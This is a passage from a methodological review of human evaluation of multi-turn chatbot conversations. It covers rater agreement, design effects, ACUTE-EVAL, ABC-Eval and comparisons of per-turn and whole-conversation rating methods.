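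Live choices can also hide faults that build up over a conversation. Suppose a chatbot tends to repeat itself after a few turns. Each time it does, the annotator can choose the other chatbot's reply, so the repetition never enters the conversation history. The weaker chatbot then continues from a better conversation than it would have produced alone, and the stronger one may have to continue from the weaker one's mistakes.

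After several turns, few conversations contain only one chatbot's replies. If A wins 60% of the choices and each choice is independent, then by the sixth turn A will have written all five earlier replies in only 8% of conversations (0.6⁵), and B in 1% (0.4⁵). A live comparison therefore gives almost no evidence of how B would behave after five turns of its own.

*PRISM-X* (2026) describes how, in PRISM, only the model whose opening reply scored highest continued the conversation. Kirk and colleagues broke ties at random. That model's earlier replies could then cause it problems in later turns, but those turns no longer compared different models. A model's later scores also came only from people who had liked its first reply at least as much as the alternatives, so they may overstate how well it would do with other people.

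Outside annotators can also rate each reply after a person has finished chatting with one chatbot. Each reply then follows the chatbot's own earlier replies, and several people can judge it. In *What is wrong with you?* (2022), three crowdworkers rated each chatbot reply in 119 finished conversations on a three-point scale. Their agreement was low (alpha = 0.31), so this method doesn't guarantee consistent ratings either.

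### Six ratings from one conversation

Six choices from one conversation contain less information than six choices from six conversations. The same person makes all six, often about the same topic, and each choice affects what they rate next. If that person likes long replies, the preference can influence every choice.

The loss depends on how strongly ratings from the same conversation correlate. Suppose a conversation has m ratings, each with variance σ², and any two of them have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average is

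(σ² / m) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

The first part is the variance that m independent ratings would have. The second part is called the design effect. With six turns and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 5 × 0.3 = 2.5, so the six ratings count as 6 / 2.5 = 2.4 independent ones.

| Correlation within a conversation | Design effect for six ratings | Equivalent independent ratings |
|---|---|---|
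| 0 | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 4.0 |
| 0.3 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 6.0 | 1.0 |

Each additional rating from the same conversation adds less information than the one before. If ratings within a conversation have a correlation of 0.3, twelve of them count as 2.8 independent ratings, and the total can never exceed 3.3 (1 / 0.3), however long the conversation is.

Smith and colleagues collected an average of 231 live choices for each comparison and question, typically six per conversation, from about 38 conversations. If the choices were independent, a win rate near 50% would have a 95% margin of error of about 6 points either way. If choices within the same conversation had a correlation of 0.3, the 231 choices would be equivalent to about 92 independent ones, and the margin would be about 10 points.

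The study's significance test treated each turn as independent, so it probably made the live method look more precise than it was. The researchers also tried giving each conversation to whichever chatbot won more turns, which avoids the problem, but they didn't use this approach in the test because it left far fewer ratings and needed more conversations to reach significance. Some of that apparent disadvantage must come from the turn-by-turn test counting related choices as independent. Win rates also changed during a conversation, so using the same correlation for every pair of turns is only an approximation.

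Researchers can account for the correlation without guessing it by calculating clustered standard errors, which *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends for related test questions. These match the usual standard errors when ratings within a conversation are unrelated, and are equivalent to counting each conversation once when its ratings are identical. Researchers can also draw whole conversations at random, with replacement, and recalculate the win rate, repeating both steps thousands of times. The spread of the results shows the uncertainty. *evalci* (2026), a software package for comparing models, does this for any grouped data.

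Both methods need enough conversations. *GYROval* (2026) cites a common minimum of about 50 clusters for clustered standard errors, which is more than the roughly 38 conversations above. With 11 to 20 clusters, a test that should give false alarms 5% of the time gives them 8% to 12% of the time. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) also finds that standard confidence intervals can fail for small, clustered datasets.

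Fixed-history ratings need the same care. UPHELD's 153,578 labels come from 800 conversations, with five labels per candidate. No annotator judged more than 2,000 candidates, which implies at least 77 annotators, but one person's habits could still affect many labels. A margin of error that treated all the labels as independent would be much too small.

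## Rating whole conversations

Several ratings from the same conversation partly repeat one another. Rating each conversation once, as a whole, avoids this problem, but the score depends on much more than the chatbot.

### Where a score comes from

A simple model treats the score as a sum:

score = overall average + chatbot + conversation + annotator + chance.

The conversation term covers the user's topic and conduct. A dinner menu is easier to help with than a tax dispute, and a chatbot looks better when the user says clearly what they want. The annotator term is severity, since some people rarely give a 5. The chance term covers moods, misreadings and anything else left over, including one person's fondness for one chatbot's style. If the terms are independent, their variances add up. Here is an invented example for scores from 1 to 5:

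| Source | Variance |
|---|---|
| Chatbot | 0.10 |
| User's topic and conduct | 0.25 |
| Annotator's severity | 0.25 |
| Chance | 0.40 |
| Total | 1.00 |

Two people who read the same transcript are rating the same chatbot and the same conversation, so their scores would have a correlation of (0.10 + 0.25) / 1.00 = 0.35.

In a comparison of chatbots, the conversation term is due to chance, because one chatbot may get easier users than another. Having more people rate the same conversation doesn't reduce this term. If five people rate one conversation, their average rating of the chatbot has an error variance of 0.25 + (0.25 + 0.40) / 5 = 0.38, compared with (0.25 + 0.25 + 0.40) / 5 = 0.18 if each person rates a different conversation.

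This approach comes from generalizability theory, which is used to estimate how well a score would hold under other, equally acceptable conditions. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on applying the theory to model judges, separates errors that change the order of the scores from errors that shift them all up or down. An annotator's severity doesn't affect a comparison if every annotator rates every chatbot, because it shifts all of that annotator's scores equally.

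In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026) had 117 crowdworkers read conversations in which one person recommended films to another. About five people rated each of the 200 conversations on 18 qualities. Differences between conversations accounted for 30% of the variation in single ratings of satisfaction and 12% of the variation in single ratings of how human the recommender seemed. When the ratings for each conversation were averaged, reliability was 0.69 for satisfaction and 0.41 for how human the recommender seemed.

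Müller and colleagues also fitted a simpler model with no severity term, which put the reliability of a single rating at zero for 17 of the 18 qualities. They conclude that differences in severity had masked the differences between conversations. This explanation doesn't work, because leaving severity out of the model only moves it into the chance term. That doesn't change the total, so the estimate for satisfaction should still have been about 0.30. Krippendorff's alpha, which also counts severity as disagreement, was 0.28. The zeros look more like a model-fitting failure than a finding about annotators.

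### Participants and readers

When each person rates only their own conversation, every conversation has just one rating, with no other to compare it to. A score of 2 could come from a weak chatbot, an awkward topic, a strict rater or a slip. If each person rates several conversations, researchers can use their average scores to estimate how strict they are, but still can't tell how much of a particular score reflects the conversation and how much is chance. Asking two people to talk to the same chatbot doesn't help much, because they will have different conversations.

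Outside readers make it possible to measure agreement, but they don't know what the user wanted or felt. *AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) collected 200 conversations in which 11 American adults discussed assigned topics, such as money or friends, with one of eight undisclosed language models. Participants rated their own conversations. In a pilot, three other annotators read seven of the conversations and tried to predict the participants' answers.

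The readers were poor at identifying what participants had been looking for, such as advice or a chance to vent. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between their answers and the participants' was 0.07 to 0.19, though this may be because the readers ticked too few options. They also predicted, on a four-point scale, how well participants thought the chatbot had suited the conversation. Any two readers gave the same prediction for only two to four of the seven conversations.

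One of the three readers happened to be the participant in one of the conversations. Rating it again weeks later, this person made the same choice between replies 60% of the time and gave a different rating for how well the chatbot had suited the conversation. Participants' own inconsistency may therefore explain some of the gap between participants and readers, although this is only one person and one conversation.

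Finch and colleagues' study of different annotator groups allows a larger comparison. On 1-to-5 scores for overall quality, agreement (alpha) was 0.28 between students who had held the conversations and students who only read them, compared with 0.46 between two student readers. Taking part probably explains some of that gap. But crowdworkers agreed with the participants (0.23) almost as well as with one another (0.29), so noise in their ratings may have hidden any effect of not taking part.

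Outside readers may even be preferable for some questions. The outside students and crowdworkers gave especially similar estimates of how much the chatbots differed in consistency, or whether they contradicted themselves. Finch and colleagues recommend outside readers for such relatively objective qualities. Someone enjoying a conversation may not notice when the chatbot contradicts itself.

### First and last impressions

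A person who rates a whole conversation has to combine many impressions and may not weight them equally. Smith and colleagues describe two effects known from psychology. In a primacy effect, early impressions count for more, and in a recency effect, the latest ones do. Both can occur together, leaving the middle with the least influence. Recency tends to be stronger when people judge immediately, as participants usually do at the end of a chat.

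Suppose one chatbot's four replies deserve scores of 5, 4, 3 and 2, and another's deserve 2, 3, 4 and 5. Both average 3.5. If an annotator weights the replies at 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the first conversation scores 3.0 and the second 4.0.

*Understanding User Satisfaction with Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2022) found that a successful suggestion in the final turn affected the overall impression more than success in earlier turns did. This may be a reasonable judgment rather than a quirk of memory, since a person who wants a film to watch has good reason to care most about whether the conversation ended with one. To test whether the extra weight is a bias, a researcher would have to put the same mistake at different points in otherwise similar conversations.

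### ACUTE-EVAL

In 2019, researchers mostly compared single replies or asked for a score at the end of a chat. *ACUTE-EVAL* (Li, Weston and Roller, 2019) proposed comparing two finished conversations instead. A reader sees them side by side, with the chatbots' messages in colour and their partners' in grey, and answers one question with no tie option. As a check, each reader first compares a conversation between two people with one involving a weak chatbot, and should prefer the first. The researchers discarded the work of readers who failed this check or never explained a choice.

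Because the same annotator rates both conversations, how harshly that person rates doesn't affect the gap between the two scores. In the invented example, the variance of that gap would fall from 1.80 with separate annotators to 1.30 with a shared one. Luck still affects the gap, since the two chatbots talked to different people about different things.

Li and colleagues chose their questions by testing 13 wordings. About 20 people answered each one about the same pair of conversations, which the researchers had picked because one speaker was clearly better.

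| Question | Share giving the more popular answer |
|---|---|
| Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation? | 87.5% |
| Which speaker is more engaging to talk to? | 82.5% |
| Which speaker is more interesting? (worded so that one had to be called interesting and the other boring) | 86.7% |
| Which speaker is more boring to talk to? | 69.6% |
| Which speaker sounds more human? | 76.9% |

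These shares are higher than the rate at which two people would agree. A share of 87.5% corresponds to two people agreeing 78% of the time, and a share of 69.6% corresponds to 58%.

The test was too small to distinguish between similar wordings. Even the 17-point gap between the "interesting" and "boring" questions has an approximate 95% interval of −8 to 42 points. High agreement also shows only that people answered alike, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that raters may have understood a question differently than intended.

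ACUTE-EVAL can also use self-chats, in which a chatbot plays both speakers, so researchers don't have to pay people to hold the conversations. When Li and colleagues compared seven chatbots and human speakers, self-chats produced the same ranking as conversations with people, except for one chatbot from the company Hugging Face. That chatbot ranked fifth of the eight in conversations with people but lost to every other speaker in self-chats, where it quickly began producing nonsense. A self-chat tests how a chatbot responds to its own output, so a developer may learn little from it about how the chatbot responds to users.

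The evidence that ACUTE-EVAL detects differences better than Likert ratings is mixed. In conversations about Wikipedia topics, ACUTE-EVAL showed significant differences in eight pairings and Likert ratings in six. In a more casual task with nine pairings, Likert ratings showed significant differences in five, while ACUTE-EVAL showed them in three using conversations with people and in all nine using self-chats. The Likert ratings came from earlier papers with their own samples, so these counts don't isolate the effect of the method. The differences in self-chats are useful only if they also matter to people who talk to the chatbots.

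### Scoring live conversations from 0 to 100

Ji, Graham and colleagues (2022), in *Achieving Reliable Human Assessment of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems*, kept the participant as the annotator and tried to make the scores repeatable. They tested ten chatbots, which were five models with and without an assigned personality. The procedure had four steps:

1. A crowdworker holds six conversations in random order, five with ordinary chatbots and one with a chatbot that gives random, garbled replies. The worker writes at least ten messages in each.
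2. After each conversation, the worker moves a slider from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" for seven statements, such as "The conversation with the chatbot was interesting." The slider gives a score from 0 to 100.
3. The researchers drop workers whose scores for the garbled chatbot aren't significantly lower than their scores for the others.
4. They standardise the remaining scores and average them for each chatbot.

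A standardised score is the worker's raw score minus that worker's average, divided by that worker's standard deviation. Suppose one worker averages 70 with a standard deviation of 10 and gives a chatbot 80. Another averages 40 with a standard deviation of 20 and gives it 60. Both standardised scores are 1. Standardising removes differences in workers' severity, but if a worker happens to get five weak chatbots, it also corrects for low scores that the chatbots deserved.

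The check doesn't require workers to agree with one another, so it doesn't directly penalise unusual tastes. It also catches workers who give everything a high score, whom a check with only good conversations would miss. But it could remove a careful worker who found all six chatbots equally bad.

Ji and colleagues ran the whole study twice with the same set-up. The chatbots' overall scores correlated at 0.969 between the two runs.

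| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 249 | 248 |
| Workers who passed the check | 173 (69.5%) | 139 (56.0%) |
| Conversations kept | 1,075 of 1,525 | 838 of 1,480 |
| Average time per conversation | 6.7 minutes | 7.2 minutes |

The drop in the pass rate is so large that it is unlikely to be due to chance, so the mix of workers had probably changed, which makes the match between the runs more impressive. In a third run, where the researchers set the topic instead of letting workers choose, the scores correlated at 0.984 with those from the first.

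Standardising contributed little to this result, since the raw scores from the first two runs already had a correlation of 0.959. Each worker rated several chatbots, so most differences in how harshly workers rated would have averaged out anyway.

A run cost no more than $250, or $25 per chatbot, which Ji and colleagues describe as low cost. It was cheap mainly because workers earned only roughly $1.50 an hour. They were paid $0.99 for six conversations, which took about 40 minutes in total. At $10 an hour, the first run would have cost about $1,700.

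### How a correlation of 0.969 fits with weak agreement

In the invented example, two people who each talk to the same chatbot and rate their own conversation share nothing but the chatbot, so their scores have a correlation of only 0.10. If a researcher averages 100 such scores per chatbot, all from different people, the variance of everything except the chatbot shrinks from 0.90 to 0.009. Averages from a repeat of the study would then have an expected correlation with the first set of

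0.10 / (0.10 + 0.009) ≈ 0.92.

The Spearman–Brown formula gives the same result.

This correlation also depends on which chatbots are in the test. If they were closer in quality, with a variance of 0.01 instead of 0.10, the expected correlation would be only 0.53. Ji's ten chatbots included six fairly good ones and four much weaker ones, and that gap helps make the correlation high. For the top six alone, the published scores give a correlation of about 0.82.

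Ji's two runs had a correlation of 0.969, but their results still differed. The ten chatbots make 45 pairs, and the conclusion about statistical significance was the same in both runs for 82% of the pairs and different for the rest (about eight). The same chatbot ranked first both times, but the one ranked sixth in the first run ranked fourth in the second.

Individual workers' scores were less consistent than the averages. Among workers who passed the check, the correlation between the scores of two workers assigned the same set of chatbots was most often between 0.6 and 0.7. That is high for people who had different conversations. The scores may correlate partly because workers tend to score the same statements higher than others among the seven, for example by rating chatbots higher for fluency than for sounding human.

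Finch and colleagues note that in Amazon's Alexa Prize, a competition for chatbots, users' and Amazon employees' average scores for 15 chatbots had a correlation of 0.93. A separate report claimed low agreement between the two groups about conversations but gave no figures. Employees' ratings were about 20% lower than users' on average. That kind of shift doesn't affect a correlation, so a correlation can show that two groups rank chatbots alike but not that they give them similar scores.

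### ABC-Eval

Developers can't tell from an overall score what to fix, and asking for separate scores on many qualities may not help. In the film conversations, Müller and colleagues found that readers' ratings of satisfaction, trust and usefulness were so closely related that they mostly reflected one general impression, a pattern psychologists call a halo effect.

In *Don't Forget Your ABC's*, Finch, Finch and Choi (2022) tried to avoid this problem by asking about specific behaviours. In their method, ABC-Eval, annotators read a conversation and answer yes-or-no questions about each chatbot reply, such as whether it ignores the user, contradicts common sense or repeats earlier information. A chatbot's score for each behaviour is the share of its replies that show it. The butter on Dana's shopping list would count as contradicting something the user said, even if the annotator liked everything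 else about the conversation.

The researchers began with 16 behaviours. In a first pilot, annotators handled four to nine labels at a time, and alpha was 0.18. After the researchers divided the work into tasks with one to four labels, alpha rose to 0.49. Part of the rise came from using more graduate-level annotators, but alpha also rose among those annotators, from 0.39 to 0.50. The final procedure also trained annotators on three practice conversations, showed them their mistakes and excluded those who made too many mistakes on the third.

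The main study used the same 400 student conversations as the comparison of annotator groups. Crowdworkers rated all of them with ABC-Eval and with more familiar methods, and a second person rated 100 of them. Agreement was higher for most ABC-Eval labels than for most of the other ratings. On these conversations, crowdworkers' alpha was 0.13 to 0.41 for whole-conversation scores and 0.10 to 0.51 for comparisons, depending on the quality they judged. ABC-Eval's questions may be only part of the reason for its higher agreement, since the training and screening were for its tasks.

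ABC-Eval takes much longer than rating a whole conversation:

| Method | Median time | Estimated cost for 400 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Eight 1-to-5 scores for a whole conversation | 2.8 minutes | $374 |
| Eight choices between two conversations | 4.4 minutes per pair | $290 |
| Eight 1-to-5 scores for every reply | 19.9 minutes | $2,658 |
| ABC-Eval, all 16 behaviours | 25.6 minutes | $3,414 |
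| ABC-Eval, smaller final set | 15.2 minutes | $2,023 |

The costs are based on pay of $20 an hour and one rating per conversation or pair. They exclude the cost of holding the conversations, which would add about $1,077 at the same rate.

The behaviour labels took longer to collect, but together they predicted participants' own quality ratings better than readers' scores on the other qualities did. Failures of empathy, irrelevant replies, self-contradictions and violations of common sense were among the most informative labels, while displays of knowledge predicted quality poorly. These results come from four chatbots chosen in 2021, and current ones may annoy people in different ways.

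Finch and her co-authors recommend the behaviour labels for finding a chatbot's specific strengths and weaknesses. For measuring overall quality, they suggest that a 1-to-5 score for the whole conversation may be the most cost-effective.

### Recent studies

There is little recent evidence on how often people agree about the overall quality of long conversations with current chatbots. The *AttuneBench* pilot comes close to measuring this, but it covered only seven conversations and asked readers to predict someone else's ratings. Most other studies from 2025 and 2026 asked narrower questions or used different kinds of conversation.

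As with single replies, agreement can be very high when the question is narrow. Three annotators rated the same 175 conversations for *ConvoDrift* (2026), a dataset about changes of tone during a conversation. Their alpha was 0.76 for whether the tone had drifted and 0.96 for whether the conversation was coherent from turn to turn. Annotators for *MEDAL* (2025) marked whether chatbots had shown particular faults and agreed in over 89% of cases on average. Agreement was above 95% for false or unsafe statements and about 74% for repetitiveness. These are raw percentages, and if unsafe statements were rare, annotators would have agreed about them most of the time by chance.

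People can disagree even on a question that sounds factual if it doesn't fit the conversation. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), two of the researchers judged whether the user's task in each of 300 real chatbot conversations had been completed, partly completed or not completed. They agreed on 62%, with a kappa of 0.25. Many of the disagreements involved conversations with no task to complete, such as one where the user says "Hi" and the chatbot asks how it can help. Clearer instructions for those cases would probably have raised agreement more than adding annotators would.

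Agreement was also low in *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), where crowdworkers read transcripts of AI agents interacting and checked a model's findings about persuasion and deception. On the 53 transcripts that two people rated, they agreed on 68% of one set of questions and 76% of another, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.27 and 0.14.

Annotators may also score a very long conversation differently because they read different parts of it. The conversations in *Beyond a Million Tokens* (2025), a test of chatbots' long-term memory, were too long to read in full, so annotators read the first 25 turns and then sampled later ones. They could all miss a contradiction between a message near the start and one thousands of lines later.

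## Experiments comparing single-turn, per-turn and whole-conversation ratings

In 2022, Smith and colleagues compared five evaluation methods on the same four chatbots. Workers said which chatbot they preferred, which seemed more human and which was more interesting.

### Five methods and three pairs of chatbots

Every comparison involved BlenderBot 3B, a Facebook chatbot with 2.7 billion parameters. The researchers compared it with three close relatives:

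- Fine-tuning pair: a model of the same size that had trained on Reddit posts but had no further training on conversations.
- Length pair: BlenderBot 3B without its rule that every reply must have at least 20 tokens (words or parts of words).
- Size pair: a version of BlenderBot with only 90 million parameters.

In two of the methods, workers compared finished conversations as in ACUTE-EVAL, using either chats with people or self-chats. In two others, workers rated one chatbot at a time. To turn those ratings into win rates, the researchers repeatedly drew ratings of two chatbots at random and counted how often BlenderBot 3B's was higher. These are its win rates on the preference question:

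| Method | Fine-tuning pair | Length pair | Size pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between two replies at every turn | 93% | 74% | 49% |
| Choose between two whole conversations with people | 70% | 77% | 56% |
| Choose between two whole self-chats | 66% | 82% | 55% |
| Mark each reply from one chatbot | 64% | 55% | 59% |
| Score one whole conversation from 1 to 5 | 71% | 58% | 60% |

Pairwise per-turn ratings took an average of 5.73 hours of work for each pair of chatbots on each question, and pairwise whole-conversation ratings took 6.03. Rating one chatbot at a time took 4.39 hours per chatbot, which covered the per-turn marks and the final scores on all three questions.

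BlenderBot 3B's lead was not largest under the same method in every pair. Smith and colleagues suggest that the Reddit model's replies often made little sense in context, which was obvious to someone taking part in the conversation but less so to someone reading it afterwards. Differences in length may be easiest to see when two whole conversations are side by side.

### Counting turns instead of conversations

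The per-turn figures in the first row are shares of conversations, not of replies. The researchers counted each conversation as a win for whichever chatbot won more of turns 2 to 6. For the fine-tuning pair, workers preferred BlenderBot 3B's reply in 82% of those turns, but the chatbot won 93% of the conversations.

Rating a conversation by which chatbot won most of its turns exaggerates any lead. If a chatbot wins 82% of turns and the turns are independent, it will win at least three of five turns in 96% of conversations. If it wins 67% of turns, it will do so in 80%. The published figures are slightly lower, at 93% and 74%, so choices within the same conversation seem to have been only weakly related.

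The higher win rate across conversations isn't stronger evidence than the lower share of individual choices. The published percentages are consistent with BlenderBot 3B winning 25 of 27 conversations in the fine-tuning pair, about 4.4 standard errors above an even split. Its 82% share of the 135 individual choices is about 7.5 standard errors above an even split, if the choices are independent.

| Pair | Question | Share of turns 2 to 6 | Share of conversations won on turns | Whole-conversation choice |
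|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Preference | 82% | 93% | 70% |
| Fine-tuning | More human | 84% | 93% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning | More interesting | 75% | 85% | 59% |
| Length | Preference | 67% | 74% | 77% |
| Length | More human | 68% | 79% | 77% |
| Length | More interesting | 70% | 84% | 85% |
| Size | Preference | 52% | 49% | 56% |
| Size | More human | 56% | 54% | 61% |
| Size | More interesting | 52% | 55% | 59% |

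In a direct count of turns, per-turn choices give BlenderBot 3B a larger lead than whole-conversation choices do on all three questions for the fine-tuning pair, but a smaller lead on all three for the other two pairs. The differences between methods on the size pair are small enough to be due to chance, but the 30-point difference on which chatbot seemed more human is too large to be.

The whole-conversation figures are also less certain than they look. They come from an average of 324 comparisons per question for each pair of chatbots, but each conversation could appear in many comparisons. Eighteen conversations per chatbot would be enough to make 324 different pairs of conversations, and a few unusual ones could then affect a large share of the results.

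Smith and colleagues also chose which turns to count after seeing which ones separated the chatbots best. They dropped the first turn from the pairwise ratings and the first two from the single-chatbot ratings. Choosing turns this way favours the per-turn methods, but only slightly in the pairwise case. Including the first turn would lower BlenderBot 3B's share on the preference question in its three comparisons from 82% to 80%, from 67% to 63% and from 52% to 48%.

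### The assumed winner

The researchers expected BlenderBot 3B to be better in every pair, and treated a higher win rate for it as a sign of a better method. That assumption is reasonable for the fine-tuning pair but more doubtful for the size pair. Earlier whole-conversation comparisons using self-chats found no significant difference between the two chatbots in the size pair, so the per-turn result of 49% may be correct.

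For the two chatbots that differ in reply length, the assumption could make a rating method look better because it exaggerates how much people like long replies. Workers who chose BlenderBot 3B often used words such as "detailed" in their explanations, while those who chose the other version used "simple", "short" and "direct". When workers rated one chatbot at a time, BlenderBot 3B's win rate on preference was only 55% to 58%. Someone who uses a single chatbot never sees its replies next to shorter ones, so this smaller lead may be a better estimate of how much users would care about length.

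These objections leave a fairly narrow finding, that per-turn choices were much better at exposing a chatbot whose replies often didn't fit the conversation. Whole-conversation choices produced larger leads when the chatbots' replies differed in length, but it's unclear whether those leads were more accurate.

### The first reply and later replies

Because workers chose between replies at every turn, the same data show what the researchers would have found if they had stopped after one reply. These are BlenderBot 3B's win rates on preference by turn:

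| Pair | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Turn 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 70% | 78% | 74% | 89% | 81% | 89% |
| Length | 40% | 56% | 67% | 67% | 74% | 72% |
| Size | 26% | 56% | 51% | 54% | 38% | 62% |

Each figure has a margin of error of roughly 15 points, so the smaller changes mean little. Win rates were generally closer to 50% in the first two turns than later, except for the pair of chatbots that differed in size. In that pair, workers preferred the smaller chatbot's first reply by about three to one, and the other two questions gave similar results. The larger chatbot, BlenderBot 3B, began with "Hi" or "Hello" much less often, which probably explains its poor start.

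A researcher who judged only the first reply would have ranked the small chatbot well ahead, although later turns showed little difference. This case is extreme because the worker's opening message was always "Hi!", whereas single-turn tests usually begin with a real request that gives the chatbots more information to respond to.

BlenderBot 3B's improvement against the other chatbots over later turns may only mean that later messages were harder to answer well than a greeting. It doesn't show that the other chatbots' faults built up, since both chatbots in a pair continued from the same history.

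### Final scores and repeatability

When workers rated one chatbot at a time, their ratings of later replies generally predicted the final score better than their ratings of earlier ones. Smith and colleagues see this as a possible recency effect, though later replies may deserve more weight because they can contradict something said earlier.

To check repeatability, the researchers divided the ratings into blocks of 45 minutes' work and calculated how much the win rates varied between blocks.

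| Method | Standard deviation of win rates between blocks |
|---|---|
| Choose between whole self-chats | 6 to 9 points |
| Choose between replies, counting turns | 8 to 11 points |
| Mark each reply from one chatbot, counting turns | 12 to 14 points |
| Score one whole conversation from 1 to 5 | 14 to 16 points |
| Mark each reply from one chatbot, counting conversations | 15 to 17 points |
| Choose between replies, counting conversations | 13 to 24 points |

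Smith and colleagues consider the whole-conversation scores less attractive because they varied more than those from the first three methods in the table. They seem to have varied more mainly because each block contained so few of them. On average, 45 minutes of work produced about 12 whole-conversation scores and 70 marks for individual replies.

If those marks had been independent and as informative as the scores, six times as many should have cut the variation by more than half. It fell only slightly, partly because a yes-or-no mark contains less information than a score from 1 to 5, and partly because the marks came from the same person in the same conversation and so had a large design effect. Pairwise choices were less correlated with each other, possibly because they cancel out differences in how strict raters are.

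### Agreement on first turns, later turns and conversations

Win rates don't show whether two people would give the same rating. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) measured this agreement separately for first and second turns in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They had six models answer 80 two-part questions. In one, the models had to suggest five artworks that could become interactive experiences for children, then give a concrete plan for the second artwork. Each model continued from its own first answer. Fifty-eight people, mostly graduate students, voted on the first answers and then on the second.

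| | First turn | Second turn |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with ties included | 63% | 67% |
| Agreement when both people chose a winner | 81% | 82% |

People therefore agreed with each other at least as often on the second turn as on the first. The four-point rise in agreement could be due to chance, and judging by the published counts, most of it came from pairs of annotators who both declared a tie.

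The annotators' votes weren't fully independent. When someone disagreed with GPT-4, the website showed them GPT-4's judgement and let them change their vote, which they were willing to do in 34% of cases. The agreement figures are probably too high for both turns if they include the changed votes. An annotator's opinion of the first answer may also have influenced their second vote.

Annotators favoured Claude and GPT-3.5 more on the follow-up questions than on the opening ones, so a single-turn test would have underestimated those models' advantage over weaker ones.

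Longer conversations don't necessarily produce less agreement either. In *Learning an Efficient Multi-Turn Dialogue Evaluator from Multiple LLM Judges* (2025), five annotators rated the overall quality of conversations of two to ten turns. All five agreed on 45% of conversations, four on 25% and three on 30%. That works out to an average agreement of about 69% to 72% between any two annotators, which is in the usual range for single replies.

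In *INTERMT* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2025), annotators rated conversations that mixed text and images. They scored each turn from 0 to 3 on four qualities, then scored the whole conversation on five others. Agreement was 82.8% to 86.3% for the turn-level qualities and 80.6% to 83.7% for the conversation-level ones.

Some qualities may be easier to judge than others, so the closest comparison is between similar ones. Agreement on whether the text matched the images was 82.8% for single turns and 80.6% for whole conversations. For single turns, agreement on whether a reply fitted the earlier conversation was 85.9%. For whole conversations, agreement on the chatbot's overall awareness of context was 82.1%. The published margins of error are 2 to 3.5 points, so neither difference is conclusive. Reviewers also sent inconsistent annotations back to be redone, which raises agreement and could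 hide a larger gap.

Chen, Hong and colleagues argue that whole-conversation preferences are more stable than turn-level ones. They found that models trained on whole-conversation preferences predicted turn-level preferences better than models trained on turn-level preferences predicted whole-conversation ones. The human agreement figures don't support their claim, although agreement and model predictions measure different things.

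### Choosing one reply or several

Developers often don't know in advance which chatbot is better. In *Towards Credible Human Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialog Systems Using Interactive Setup*, Liu, Lange and colleagues (2023) criticised Smith and colleagues for assuming a winner, and tested per-turn designs without that assumption. They used four chatbots based on GPT-2. Workers chatted for at least ten turns and saw replies from one, two or four chatbots at each turn. Some workers had to choose the best reply, while others could select every appropriate reply or none.

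One chatbot led each of the other three by 22 to 24 points when workers had to choose between two replies, but by only 6 to 12 points when they could select both. Forced choices make slight preferences easier to detect, but Liu and colleagues warn that forcing a choice can exaggerate the difference between two similar chatbots.

The researchers planned for 196 turns with forced choices and 667 when workers could select both. The smaller number overstates the efficiency of forced choice because the two calculations assumed leads of different sizes. With 196 turns, a study can reliably detect a 60–40 split, which is a lead of 20 points. The 667 turns were enough to detect a lead of 10 points, for which forced choice would need about 780. In practice, forced choice produced such large leads that about 200 turns per pair were enough to find significant differences in all three pairs.

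Rating one chatbot at a time worked poorly. Workers approved 83% to 94% of the replies, and the smallest chatbot ranked first, although it had clearly lost in the pairwise comparison. Each score came from only 11 to 13 conversations, and the researchers couldn't distinguish satisfied workers from those who approved everything.

The order of the replies affected workers' choices even in the pairwise comparisons. Workers selected the first reply 55% of the time and the second 49% (some could select both). This six-point gap is as large as some of the leads between chatbots.

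### Several chatbots in one conversation

Ma, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *FFAEVAL*, had students send each message to five chatbots at once and choose the best reply, which then became part of a conversation history that all five shared. They tested this on five English chatbots and five Chinese chatbots, and compared the resulting rankings with scores that three annotators had given to separate whole conversations.

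| Method | Chatbot pairs in the same order as in the whole-conversation scores (English, Chinese) | Time for 2,000 replies in minutes (English, Chinese) |
|---|---|---|
| Rank single replies to a fixed history | 8 of 10, 8 of 10 | 415, 335 |
| Talk to two chatbots side by side and vote | 8 of 10, 9 of 10 | 665, 500 |
| Talk to five chatbots with a shared history | 10 of 10, 10 of 10 | 250, 300 |
| Score whole conversations | Used as the standard | 530, 500 |

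For the five English chatbots, scores from single replies had a correlation of 0.84 with the whole-conversation scores, compared with 0.98 for scores from the shared conversation. This suggests that ranking single replies misses something that whole-conversation ratings capture, but five chatbots are too few to be sure. The 95% interval for the 0.84 correlation runs from about −0.16 to 0.99.

Ma, Yao and colleagues also recalculated the English ranking using only the start of each conversation. With one or two turns, it did not converge on the full ranking, however many conversations they included. They attribute this to some chatbots giving good opening replies but doing badly in longer conversations. The test favours longer conversations because it treats the method's own full ranking as correct, although that ranking also matched the separate whole-conversation scores.

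When the researchers let each chatbot keep its own history, the one that won the first turn was significantly more likely to win later ones. Users probably responded to the reply they liked best, so their messages fitted the other chatbots' replies less well. But a better chatbot would also tend to win both early and late turns, so the test doesn't prove that the first win caused the later ones.

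Liu and colleagues found no such advantage for the previous turn's winner. The two results are compatible because the chatbots in their study shared a conversation history, so the messages they received always made sense.

### When more turns add noise or information

These studies don't support a general rule that people agree less about conversations than about single replies. The differences on MT-Bench and in INTERMT were only a few points and went in opposite directions.

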